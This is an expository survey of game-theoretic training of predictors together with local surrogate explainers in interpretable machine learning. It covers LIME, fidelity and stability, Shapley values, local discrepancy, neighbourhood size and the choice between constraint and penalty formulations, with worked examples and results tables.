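# Games between predictors and local explainers in interpretable machine learning

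## Prediction models, local surrogate explanations and games

Interpretable machine learning is the study of methods for making the behaviour of prediction models understandable to people. Many accurate models, including deep neural networks, compute their outputs from thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and reading those numbers explains little about a particular prediction. One common response is to approximate the model near a single input with a much simpler function. Since 2018, some researchers have trained the complex model together with the simple functions that describe it, and analysed this as a game in which the complex model is one player and the simple functions are the others.

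The complex model is a *predictor*: a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, say the recorded features of a house, and returns a prediction $f(x)$, say its price. In supervised learning, training starts from $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ with known answers $y_i$ and adjusts $f$ to make the *task loss* small:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures the error on one example. For prices it is often the squared error, so a prediction of 280 for a house that sold at 300 gives a loss of 400. The sum contains no term for how easily a person could describe $f$. Two predictors can have the same task loss even if one is nearly linear around a given house and the other bends sharply there.

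### Local surrogates and LIME

*EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) defines a local surrogate, also called a *local explainer*, as a function $g$ that replicates the behaviour of an opaque model in some region of the input space. The best-known method for producing one is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). In that paper's opening example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME returns a short list of symptoms with weights. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

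To explain $f(x)$, LIME first represents $x$ in terms that a person can read, such as a list of the words present in a text or a list of patches of similar pixels in an image. It then makes many altered copies of $x$ by randomly deleting words or greying out patches, and records the output of $f$ on each copy. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to $x$. Finally, it uses these weights to fit a simple function $g$ to the recorded outputs. LIME doesn't use the true answers $y$, so $g$ approximates $f$ even where $f$ is wrong.

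The explanation is the solution of

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad L(f,g,\pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

$G$ is the *explainer family*, the set of simple functions allowed as explanations, such as linear functions or shallow decision trees. Each $z$ is an altered copy of $x$, and $z'$ is its readable version. The weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ decreases with the distance $D$ from $x$, at a rate set by the width $\sigma$. $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity, measured for example by the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear function. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues make $\Omega$ infinite when $g$ uses more than $K$ words. Since they cannot solve the resulting problem exactly, they pick $K$ words with the Lasso (a regression method that sets most weights to zero) and then fit the weights by least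 squares.

LIME only needs to be able to run $f$. With 5,000 altered copies, it took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest, and about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Google's Inception image network. The explanations can be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

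### Fidelity and stability

Two measures of an explanation's quality recur throughout this literature. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, write them as averages over a *neighbourhood* $N_x$, a probability distribution over points near $x$:

$$F(f,g,N_x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\big[(g(x') - f(x'))^2\big], \qquad S(f,e,N_x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\big[\lVert e(x,f) - e(x',f) \rVert_2^2\big]$$

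The *fidelity* measure $F$ is the average squared gap between explainer and predictor. The *stability* measure $S$ uses $e(x,f)$, the explanation the method returns at $x$, which is typically a list of weights. Lower values are better for both measures.

For example, suppose a straight line is used to explain $f(x) = x^2$ near $x = 1$. The least-squares line through the outputs at 0, 1 and 2 is $2x - \tfrac{1}{3}$, and its average squared gap from $f$ at those points is about 0.22. If the three points are 0.9, 1 and 1.1 instead, the slope is still 2 but the gap shrinks to about 0.00002. So fidelity depends heavily on how wide the neighbourhood is. The example also illustrates stability, because moving the centre from 1 to 1.1 changes the slope from 2 to 2.2. If $f$ were a straight line, the gap would be zero at any width and the slope would never change.

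The formula above compares explanations at neighbouring points, but "stability" can also mean agreement between repeated runs at the same point with fresh random samples. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, use the word in this second sense and call agreement between neighbouring points "regularity". *ABLE* (2025), which proposes another local explanation method, uses "stability" for both. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, also compare neighbouring points, but they look for the worst case, which is the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input.

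### What goes wrong after training

An explainer fitted to a finished predictor may be unable to approximate it well. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictor is highly non-linear even close to $x$, no sparse linear function will be faithful to it. How often this happens varies widely. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos ran LIME on eight neural networks, each with four hidden layers and trained on a different tabular dataset. They measured fidelity with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the predictor's outputs that the explainer reproduces (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than a constant).

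| Dataset | $R^2$, linear explainer | $R^2$, decision-tree explainer | Repeat-run agreement, linear explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.980 |
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.999 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.998 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.999 |

On California Housing, the linear explainer gave practically the same answer every time but missed about 70% of the predictor's behavior, so a user who reran LIME as a check would have been wrongly reassured. No family of explainers is best on every dataset. Trees do clearly better on the first two datasets and clearly worse on the last two. The most flexible explainer in the comparison, a decision tree converted into a small neural network, reached only 0.577 on Digits.

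Some of this poor fidelity comes from the explainer itself. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) varied LIME's width when explaining a neural network on the Wine dataset. The root mean square error on predicted probabilities was 0.064 at width 0.1, 0.499 at LIME's default width and 0.811 at width 4. At width 4 the explanation was less accurate than a constant guess of one half, which can never be off by more than 0.5. They argue that the default is too wide to count as local. Sampling also matters. LEMON, which also fits a linear function but draws its points directly from the neighbourhood, had an error of 0.339 at width 4. That is far better than LIME but still poor, and the remaining error has more to do with the shape of the predictor.

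Narrowing the neighbourhood, the obvious fix, can make explanations less stable. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a bound for C-LIME, a variant of LIME for continuous inputs: the explanations at two points differ by at most $\nabla f_{\max}/(2\sigma)$ times the distance between the points, where $\nabla f_{\max}$ is the steepest gradient of the predictor. A narrower neighbourhood (smaller $\sigma$) or a steeper predictor loosens the bound. Actual explanations may be more stable than the bound guarantees, but the experiments of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that the problem is real. LIME's explanations were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring points for a two-layer neural network. On handwritten digits, adding a little noise barely changed the predicted probability but changed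 LIME's explanation a lot.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the purpose of an explanation determines whether it *should* hold steady when the predictor does not. Someone debugging a model wants the explanation to include every quirk, whereas someone trying to understand the phenomenon behind the data wants only what the model relies on consistently. Seppäläinen and colleagues stress that several different surrogates may fit the same point almost equally well, so even high fidelity does not single out one explanation.

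### Simple by design, explained afterwards, or shaped in training

Researchers have usually dealt with opaque predictors in one of two ways. Some restrict themselves to predictors that are simple by design, such as small decision trees or short lists of rules. Others train whatever predicts best and explain it afterwards with a method such as LIME. Plumb and colleagues object that the first approach may reduce accuracy and that the second usually offers "no recourse" when the explanations turn out badly. The second objection is a little strong, since Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users the estimated fidelity and choosing a different explainer family where it is low. But these remedies don't change the predictor, which was not trained to be easy to explain. If it is strongly nonlinear near $x$, the user can only report the fact, shrink the region or accept a more complicated explanation.

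A third option is to change the predictor while it is still learning. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Game-Theoretic Interpretability for Temporal Modeling*, describe this as an intermediate regime in which the predictor keeps its full flexibility, but training encourages behaviour that a simple function can approximate locally. They frame the training as a game between predictor and explainers, which Lee, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Transparency for Structured Data*, extended to molecules and other structured data. Plumb and colleagues pursue the same goal without a game by adding a penalty to the training loss. All of these researchers advocate the third option, so their account of the other two options' drawbacks may be biased.

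### Players, best responses and equilibria

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. A *player* is anything that makes a choice, a *strategy* is one of the choices open to it, and each player has a cost that depends on the strategies all the players choose. Here an optimisation routine makes the choices, and each strategy is a function.

Suppose the predictor has to output a single number $a$ at a point where the right answer is 4, and the explainer has to pick a number $b$ to imitate it. The costs are:

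- predictor: $(a-4)^2 + (a-b)^2$, a task loss plus a penalty for disagreeing with the explainer
- explainer: $(a-b)^2 + b^2$, a penalty for infidelity plus one for complexity, which pulls $b$ towards zero

A *best response* is the strategy that minimises a player's cost while the other's strategy stays fixed. Setting the derivatives to zero gives $a = (4+b)/2$ for the predictor and $b = a/2$ for the explainer. If they take turns starting from $b = 0$, the predictor moves to 2, the explainer to 1, the predictor to 2.5 and the explainer to 1.25, and their strategies converge to $a = 8/3$, $b = 4/3$. At this point, called a *Nash equilibrium*, each strategy is a best response to the other, so neither player can lower its cost by moving alone. This game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, but other games can have several, or none if players may not randomise.

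The outcome changes if the players move in a fixed order and the first anticipates the second's response. In a *leader-follower* game (economists also call it a Stackelberg game), the leader commits to a strategy and the follower gives its best response. If the predictor leads, the explainer responds with $b = a/2$, so the predictor minimises $(a-4)^2 + (a/2)^2$. This gives $a = 3.2$ and $b = 1.6$. The predictor's loss drops from about 3.56 to 3.2, while the explainer's rises from about 3.56 to 5.12. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because with $b$ held at 1.6 the predictor would do better at $a = 2.8$. The predictor stays at 3.2 because the explainer would respond to a lower $a$ by lowering $b$.

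Had both players minimised one common sum, $(a-4)^2 + (a-b)^2 + b^2$, the order would not have mattered, because both versions would end at $a = 8/3$ and $b = 4/3$. The effect of the order can therefore depend on whether the predictor and explainers share an objective. In ordinary LIME, only the explainer moves, giving a single best response to a fixed predictor.

### Two meanings of "co-operative game"

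Lee and colleagues call their game co-operative because the players' aims are aligned. The explainers try to match the predictor, and the predictor gains by being easy to match. Explanation research also uses the phrase in a different sense. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) gives the standard definition, in which a co-operative game is a set of players $D$ and a value function $v$ that assigns a number to every subset of the players, called a coalition. The task is to divide the value of the full set among the players. When the method is applied to a prediction, the players are parts of the input. In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021), for example, they can be characters, words or neurons.

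The usual rule of division is the Shapley value, which gives player $j$ of $d$ players its average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{A \subseteq D \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|A|!\,(d-|A|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(A \cup \{j\}) - v(A)\big]$$

Take $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, with two independent features that average zero, and let $v(A)$ be the expected prediction when only the features in $A$ are known. At $x = (2, 3)$ the prediction is 11. The expected prediction is 2 if only the first feature is known and 3 if only the second is. If the first feature is added first, it contributes 2 and the second contributes 9. In the other order, the second contributes 3 and the first contributes 8. Averaged over both orders, the first feature contributes 5 and the second 6, which add up to 11.

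Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the popular method SHAP on this rule. They also proved that LIME's objective yields exactly these values for a particular choice of weights $\pi_x$ with no complexity penalty, which is one reason the two methods often appear together. Researchers dispute whether the Shapley value suits this purpose. Il Idrissi and colleagues point out that the axioms supporting it govern only how to divide $v$, not which $v$ to use. This dispute does not affect the predictor-explainer game. In a Shapley calculation, the predictor is already fixed and the features choose nothing, so there are no best responses to compute. In the game of Lee and colleagues, the players are functions, each chosen to minimise its own objective, and there is no payoff to divide.

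## The local discrepancy: how far a predictor is from a simple function near a point

The predictor and the explainers influence each other through a single quantity, the *local discrepancy*. Lee and colleagues defined it in 2018 for time series, and Lee and colleagues carried it over to molecules in 2019. The predictor $f$ can be any function, and $\mathcal{G}$ is the explainer family. Each training input $x_i$ has a neighbourhood $\mathcal{B}(x_i)$, here a finite set of $m_i$ inputs. A deviation $d(y, y')$, such as the squared difference, measures how far apart two outputs are and is zero only when they are equal. The local discrepancy at $x_i$ is the average deviation between $f$ and the member of $\mathcal{G}$ that fits it best on the neighbourhood:

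$$\Delta_i(f) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \frac{1}{m_i} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{B}(x_i)} d\big(f(x), g(x)\big)$$

The minimizing function, $\hat{g}_{x_i}$, is the local explainer at $x_i$ and the explainer's best response to $f$ in the game. The formula resembles LIME's objective, but it weights every point in the neighbourhood equally and has no complexity penalty, since the choice of $\mathcal{G}$ already limits how complicated $g$ can be. LIME is mainly meant to produce $g$, but Lee and colleagues also care about the leftover error, which they treat as a property of $f$ that training can reduce.

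The size of that error depends on the family. Take $f(x) = x^2$ again, with the neighbourhood 0, 1, 2 and squared deviation:

| Explainer family | Best fit | Local discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | $5/3$ | 2.89 |
| Straight lines | $2x - \tfrac{1}{3}$ | 0.22 |
| Trees with one split | 0.5 at the first two points, 4 at the third | 0.17 |
| Trees of depth two | exact | 0 |

A step function fits the parabola slightly better than a line does, so a discrepancy means little until we know which family of simple functions it refers to. For straight lines and three evenly spaced points, the formula reduces to $(f_1 - 2f_2 + f_3)^2/18$, where $f_1, f_2, f_3$ are the outputs in order. The expression in parentheses measures how sharply $f$ bends, so making the predictor straighter lowers this discrepancy without restricting its height or slope.

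### Why agreement is local and approximate

No single linear function fits most datasets well, so forcing $f$ to agree with one everywhere would lose the accuracy that makes neural networks worth using. Requiring exact agreement with a linear function only within each neighbourhood can have the same effect, since, as Lee and colleagues note, strict local linearity implies global linearity. Suppose the inputs are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the neighbourhoods are {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5}, and $f$ is exactly linear on each. The first two neighbourhoods share the points 2 and 3, and only one line passes through two given points, so both have the same line. The third neighbourhood shares 3 and 4 with the second, so it has that line too, and $f$ is linear on all five inputs.

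The argument works only if the neighbourhoods overlap enough. If the only neighbourhoods were {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5}, the outputs 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 would be linear on each but still peak at 3.

A small tolerance removes the problem. A predictor can then be almost exactly linear near every point but far from linear overall. An example is $x^2$ at inputs spaced 0.1 apart from 0 to 10, with neighbourhoods of three consecutive points. Every local discrepancy is about 0.00002, but the slope of the local explainer rises from 0.2 to 19.8, and the best single line fitted to all the points has an average squared error of about 58.

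Lee and colleagues define *functional transparency* as a matter of degree: a predictor has more of it the more closely it behaves like a known, simple kind of function near each point. Researchers had already trained networks to satisfy other functional conditions. For example, a network that estimates the Wasserstein distance between two distributions must not change its output faster than its input changes, and people enforce this by clipping the network's weights or penalising steep gradients. Functional transparency differs in that it is a local condition and the user chooses the family of simple functions. It does not restrict the predictor's architecture, although finding the best explainer must remain tractable.

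### Which functions count as simple

Constant functions are the smallest family in use. With squared deviation, the best constant is the average output over the neighbourhood, and the local discrepancy is the variance of the outputs. A predictor with low local discrepancy is therefore nearly flat around each point.

A linear function $g(x) = \theta^\top x$ has a slope for each of the $d$ inputs, and an offset can be included as one more input that always equals 1. Least squares gives the best fit in closed form, which is useful in training because the best explainer can change each time the predictor does.

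For sequences, Lee and colleagues use autoregressive functions, which predict the next measurement from the last $K$:

$$g(x_{1:i}) = \theta_0 + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \theta_{k+1}\, x_{i-k}$$

The predictor is a recurrent network that takes the whole history $x_{1:i}$ and outputs a Gaussian distribution for the next measurement. The explainer approximates only the mean of that distribution. The experiments on vibrating bearings use four channels of acceleration data and $K = 2$, so the explainer has eight weights and an offset for each channel it predicts.

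The 2018 paper also describes a predictor that already has this form, in which networks compute new weights and a new offset at every step. This form alone does not make the predictor interpretable, because the offset can be any function of the history and the networks could make their predictions entirely through it. Lee and colleagues therefore measure two discrepancies, one between the weighted part and an autoregressive function with no offset, and the other between the offset and a constant.

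For molecules, the 2019 paper uses decision trees of limited depth. The predictor is a graph network that takes atoms and bonds as input. A simple function of a raw graph is hard to write down, so the tree takes a Morgan fingerprint, a list of yes-or-no entries for the chemical substructures in the molecule. Predictor and explainer can thus use different descriptions of the same object, as long as their outputs are comparable. The toxicity task has twelve outputs, and the deviation is the sum of the absolute differences between them. One tree covers all twelve, which takes less computation than fitting twelve separate trees but cannot fit better. Outputs can also be distributions. In a third task, the predictor encodes each molecule as a normal distribution, the tree returns another, and the deviation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

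Linear functions are still the most common choice for explaining finished predictors. Of the fifteen LIME variants that Bouyahia and Kalogeratos list, ten use some kind of linear explainer. The others use rules, trees, tree ensembles, Gaussian mixtures and Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's own neural decision trees. Shrestha and colleagues use splines, which are sums of hinge functions such as $\max(0, x - t)$, so they can bend at chosen points $t$. Their method and LEMON draw samples in the same way and differ mainly in the family of functions they fit, so comparing them mainly shows the effect of the family. For the neural network on the Wine data, the error at width 4 is 0.339 for the line and 0.203 for the spline. At width 0.1 the errors are 0.007 and 0.008, so the extra flexibility doesn't help where the predictor is already almost straight.

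Enlarging a family of functions never raises the minimum discrepancy, since the old functions remain available. But a family that looks more flexible may not contain the old one. On Ames Housing, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's neural decision tree reproduces less of the predictor's variation than a linear function does ($R^2$ of 0.713 against 0.865). Shrestha and colleagues maintain that splines are about as interpretable as linear functions, but their experiments measure error, not whether people understand the result.

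Making a family of explainers easier to read can also make the minimum harder to find. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) study linear explainers with at most $k$ non-zero weights, whose output must equal the predictor's at the explained point. Finding the best one requires choosing which $k$ features to use, which is NP-hard. With $k = 5$ and a limit of 120 seconds, an exact solver proved its answer optimal in every case with up to 69 features, but in only two of 60 cases with 149 or more. A much faster approximate method came close to the solver's result on all sixteen datasets. Lee and colleagues assume that the best explainer is quick to find. This is reasonable for least squares, but for trees and sparse functions a program will often return a good explainer that is not the best, and so report too high a discrepancy.

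### Choosing the neighbourhood

In a time series, the neighbourhood of step $i$ can be the window from $i - \varepsilon$ to $i + \varepsilon$, cut short at the ends of the sequence. These inputs are close in time but may be far apart in value. The bearing experiments use 20-step forecasts and $\varepsilon = 9$, so the first window covers steps 1 to 10 and the last covers steps 11 to 20. Lee and colleagues chose this radius so that the first and last explainers would share no data. Two full windows at consecutive steps share 18 of their 19 points, which keeps their explainers similar. A wider window makes the explanation change more slowly from step to step but gives the central point less influence on its own explainer.

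A molecule's neighbourhood contains all molecules whose Tanimoto similarity to it is above 0.6. Tanimoto similarity is the number of substructures two molecules share divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. Two molecules with ten substructures each are neighbours if they share eight (8/12, or 0.67) but not if they share seven (7/13, or 0.54). The user cannot choose how many neighbours a molecule has. In the toxicity dataset of 7,831 molecules, about 60% of the neighbourhoods contain more than two molecules. Those neighbourhoods have a median size of 59 and a maximum of 300.

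A third option is to generate the neighbours. Shrestha and colleagues draw a random direction and then a random distance, which gives samples from a Gaussian centred on the explained point with the far tail cut off. The Gaussian's width is its spread along each input, so the typical distance from the centre grows with the number of inputs. With 13 inputs and a width of 1, a typical sample lies about 3.6 from the centre. Koriche and colleagues work with yes-or-no features and flip each one independently with a fixed probability, about 27% in their main experiments.

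Generated neighbours are plentiful, and they test the predictor between the data points as well as at them. But they may never occur in practice, and for some inputs, such as molecules, there is no obvious way to add Gaussian noise. When the neighbourhood is a continuous region, the sum in the local discrepancy becomes an integral, which Lee and colleagues describe as intractable in general. A finite sample gives only an estimate of the integral, though learning theory can bound the estimate's error.

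### How many points are enough

A neighbourhood can be too small for the discrepancy to constrain the predictor. Suppose it contains only the inputs 1 and 2, the family is straight lines, and the predictor outputs 7 and −40. The line $54 - 47x$ passes through both points, so the discrepancy is zero. It would be zero for any other pair of outputs too, so a penalty on the discrepancy would do nothing to discourage erratic predictions. Now add the input 3, where the predictor outputs 5. The line gives −87 there, and even the best line for all three points leaves a discrepancy of about 470.

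Lee and colleagues use this idea to define an *effective neighbourhood size*. A size $m$ is effective for $\mathcal{G}$ if, for every $f$ outside $\mathcal{G}$, there is some set $\mathcal{B}$ of $m$ inputs on which no member of $\mathcal{G}$ matches $f$ exactly:

$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{B}} d\big(f(x), g(x)\big) > 0$$

For constants, two points are enough, because a function that is not constant must take different values at some pair of points. Lee and colleagues give $d + 1$ as the smallest effective size for linear functions of $d$ inputs and $2^k + 1$ for trees of depth $k$. They don't prove either number, but the reasoning is short.

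Matching a linear function to $f$ at $d$ linearly independent points means solving $d$ equations for $d$ weights. There is always exactly one solution $\theta$, so the discrepancy is zero whatever $f$ is. If $f$ is not linear, $f(x)$ differs from $\theta^\top x$ at some other input $x$. Once that input is added to the set, no linear function fits all $d + 1$ points, because the first $d$ already determine the weights.

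A tree of depth $k$ has at most $2^k$ leaves and gives one output per leaf. It can match any predictor on $2^k$ points by giving each point its own leaf. With $2^k + 1$ points, at least two must share a leaf, and if the predictor's outputs at those two differ, the tree is wrong about at least one of them.

Both counts assume that the points are well spread. Three points on one line can show that a predictor is nonlinear along that line, even if it has a hundred input variables. Similarly, a tree may fail to fit fewer than $2^k + 1$ molecules if each available substructure separates only one molecule from the rest. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller neighbourhood can constrain the predictor when its points are degenerate in this way, or when a greedy algorithm does not find the best tree.

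The bearing experiments just meet the linear requirement. Each output has nine coefficients including the offset, so a window needs at least ten points, and the shortest windows have exactly ten. Even so, the discrepancy may be a weak test of linearity in short windows. If the predictor's outputs were pure noise, least squares with $d$ coefficients fitted to $m$ points would on average leave $(m - d)/m$ of the variance unexplained. That is about 53% for a full window of 19 points but only 10% for a window of ten, so even a completely erratic predictor would look close to linear at the ends of the sequence.

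In the 2018 paper's stock-price experiment, Lee and colleagues set $\varepsilon = 6$ and $K = 7$ with four price channels, which gives at most 13 points per window, far too few to determine the 29 coefficients per output. Ordinary least squares could fit nearly any predictor exactly. They used ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients and so leaves some error even here. The resulting discrepancy depends heavily on the strength of that penalty and is weak evidence of whether the predictor is autoregressive.

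In the toxicity task, the 2019 paper gives a neighbourhood of $m$ molecules a tree of depth $\max\{\lceil \log_2 m \rceil - 1,\, 1\}$. When $m \geq 3$, the tree has fewer leaves than there are molecules. About 40% of neighbourhoods have at most two molecules, and a single split can match any predictor on them if their fingerprints differ. Those neighbourhoods put no pressure on $f$, although their molecules may also belong to larger neighbourhoods.

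### What a small discrepancy guarantees

In 2018, Lee and colleagues assumed that every function in the family was interpretable. In their 2019 paper, they write more cautiously that a model with a known local behaviour is "not necessarily itself human-interpretable". They claim only an approximate guarantee that the predictor follows that behaviour, and a measurement of how closely it does.

The weaker claim is the right one for their own examples. The explainer for the bearings has 36 numbers at each time step, nine for each of the four channels. For a neighbourhood of 300 molecules, the depth rule allows a tree with 256 leaves, nearly one for each molecule, though they also tested trees up to three levels shallower. Koriche and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people could keep track of only four or five interacting variables. The condition for an effective neighbourhood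 rules out explainers that can memorise everything, but an explainer can meet it and still be far too large to read.

A predictor can also lower its discrepancy without becoming simpler. If a classifier moves all its probabilities halfway towards 0.5, a tree can do the same, which halves the absolute gap between them. The ranking of the molecules doesn't change, and neither does any accuracy measure that depends only on ranking. Lee and colleagues recognised this and evaluated their trees by how well they reproduced the predictor's ranking, though they still trained with the absolute gap.

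Averaging causes a different problem, because the average gap can be small even when the explainer is badly wrong at the point the user asked about. Suppose a neighbourhood has 59 points, the predictor outputs 0.9 at the centre and 0.2 everywhere else, and the explainer family contains only constant functions. The best constant is about 0.21, and the average squared gap is 0.008, but the explainer is off by about 0.69 at the centre.

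To measure how often something like this happens in practice, Koriche and colleagues ran LIME on neural networks for sixteen datasets, explaining ten predictions from each. Outputs were on a scale from −1 to 1. In all 160 cases, the output of LIME's explainer differed from the predictor's at the explained point. The average difference for a dataset ranged from 0.026 to 0.783. In seven of the 80 classification cases, the difference was larger than 1, which is enough to put the explainer on the wrong side of the boundary between the classes.

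They then compared two kinds of error. The *fidelity error* is a quarter of the average squared gap between explainer and predictor over the neighbourhood, so it resembles the local discrepancy. The *relevance error* considers only the inputs for which the explainer gives the same output as it does for the explained point. In their example, a bank approves a loan and the explanation mentions the applicant's income and debt ratio. A user will naturally conclude that applicants who match on both also get loans. The relevance error is the share of such applicants whom the model would refuse. The table shows the four datasets with the largest relative differences in relevance error. "Anchored" means the sparse explainers from the exact solver, which must match the predictor at the explained point.

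| Dataset | Fidelity error, LIME | Fidelity error, anchored | Relevance error, LIME | Relevance error, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.043 | 0.007 |
| COMPAS | 0.095 | 0.106 | 0.137 | 0.070 |
| Postoperative | 0.130 | 0.140 | 0.142 | 0.069 |
| Nomao | 0.190 | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.225 |

On three of these datasets, LIME has a lower average error over the neighbourhood but about twice the error where the user would apply the explanation. Its relevance error is higher on fifteen of the sixteen datasets and tied on the other. The typical difference is smaller than it appears from the table: the median ratio is 1.3, and results vary a lot between the ten explained points. Koriche and colleagues also designed their method with relevance in mind. Still, the comparison shows that a lower average error can come with a worse explanation.

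Average error still carries some information about relevance. Koriche and colleagues prove that for an anchored explainer with at most $k$ non-zero weights,

$$\text{relevance error} \le (1 + e^{-\kappa})^k \times \text{fidelity error}$$

where a larger $\kappa$ means a narrower neighbourhood. The inputs that the explainer cannot tell apart from the explained point make up at least a fraction $(1 + e^{-\kappa})^{-k}$ of the neighbourhood, so their average error can exceed the overall average only by the inverse of that fraction. With five weights the factor is 4.8 at $\kappa = 1$ and 1.3 at $\kappa = 3$. The proof fails if the explainer misses the predictor at the explained point, and on one dataset LIME's relevance error was 5.2 times its fidelity error, above the limit of 4.8. The local discrepancy of Lee and colleagues has no anchoring condition either, although one of their training objectives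 penalises the predictor for the gap at exactly that point.

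## What the predictor and the explainers each minimise, and what each can see

In 2019, Lee and colleagues set out three training criteria that use the local discrepancy $\Delta_i(f)$. In all three, each explainer fits $f$ as closely as it can on its own neighbourhood. The criteria differ in how the predictor must respond to the error that remains.

### A limit for every neighbourhood

The *uniform constraint* sets a margin $\delta$ that no neighbourhood may exceed:

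$$\min_f \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f(x_i), y_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta_i(f) \le \delta \;\text{ for every } i$$

Within that margin, the predictor can fit the labels as closely as possible, but it loses accuracy wherever the data do not resemble the explainer family. If a time series jumps and no line comes within $\delta$ of the jump, the predictor has to smooth the jump away, however much that adds to the task loss. Lee and colleagues warn that the loss of performance may be too severe. The benefit is that the margin holds in every neighbourhood in the training set, instead of only on average. They describe this as a strict guarantee, but it does not cover new inputs, where the discrepancy can still exceed $\delta$.

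The usual way to handle such a constraint is to give each neighbourhood a *Lagrange multiplier* $\mu_i \ge 0$, a weight that changes during training, and to work with the sum

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ \mathcal{L}(f(x_i), y_i) + \mu_i \big(\Delta_i(f) - \delta\big) \Big]$$

The predictor lowers this sum and the multipliers raise it. In the simplest scheme, each round adds a small multiple of $\Delta_i(f) - \delta$ to $\mu_i$ and resets it to zero if it turns negative. The weight $\mu_i$ therefore grows while the neighbourhood is over the limit and shrinks once it is under. Lee and colleagues instead propose mirror-prox, which takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and then uses them to take the real step from the starting point.

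### One objective for both players

The *shared-objective game* replaces the limit with a penalty of fixed weight $\lambda$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ \mathcal{L}(f(x_i), y_i) + \lambda \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{1}{m_i} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{B}(x_i)} d\big(f(x), g(x)\big) \Big]$$

The predictor and the explainers all minimise this quantity. The task loss doesn't depend on the explainers, so they still only fit $f$ locally. This version drops the limit on the discrepancy in each neighbourhood. The discrepancies are small in total, but any single neighbourhood may have a large one if removing it would reduce accuracy too much.

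A calculation that is in neither paper shows how differently the two criteria behave. Suppose the data fall into three separate regions, each with three evenly spaced inputs, and each input's neighbourhood is its whole region. The labels in a region are 0, $h$ and 0, where $h$ is 0.75, 3 or 12. The explainers are straight lines, loss and deviation are both squared errors, and the predictor can take any values.

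| $h$ | Discrepancy when $f$ fits the labels | Constraint, $\delta = 0.5$: discrepancy | Constraint: task loss | Shared objective, $\lambda = 1$: discrepancy | Shared objective: task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 32 | 0.5 | 73.5 | 8 | 24 |

The constraint leaves the first region, which is already nearly straight, unchanged and flattens the sharp bend in the third, with a large loss of fit. The penalty halves the bend in all three regions. The constraint has the same effect here as a penalty with weight 0 in the first region, 1 in the second and 7 in the third, and the Lagrange multipliers must converge to these values.

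The penalty can also determine which of several equally accurate predictors training produces. Lee and colleagues generated an artificial neighbourhood and fitted a piecewise linear predictor to it twice, once together with a linear explainer and once together with a one-split tree as the explainer. The two predictors had very different shapes but the same mean squared error, 1.026.

Whether to fix $\lambda$ or $\delta$ is a general question in machine learning. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers use fixed weights too readily. A weight sets how much task loss to accept for a given reduction in the penalty, but not the level the penalty will reach, so anyone who needs a particular level has to search for a weight that produces it. In an experiment that Ramirez and colleagues replicated, which aimed to remove half of a network's parameters,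 finding a suitable weight took seven complete training runs.

Sometimes no penalty weight gives the best solution within the limit. One of their examples is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below 0.6. The best solution has $\sin x = 0.6$ and $\cos x = 0.8$. But if we minimise $\cos x + c \sin x$ instead, every $c$ below 1 gives $\sin x = 1$, which breaks the limit, and every $c$ above 1 gives $\sin x = 0$, which is lower than necessary. No value of $c$ gives $\sin x = 0.6$.

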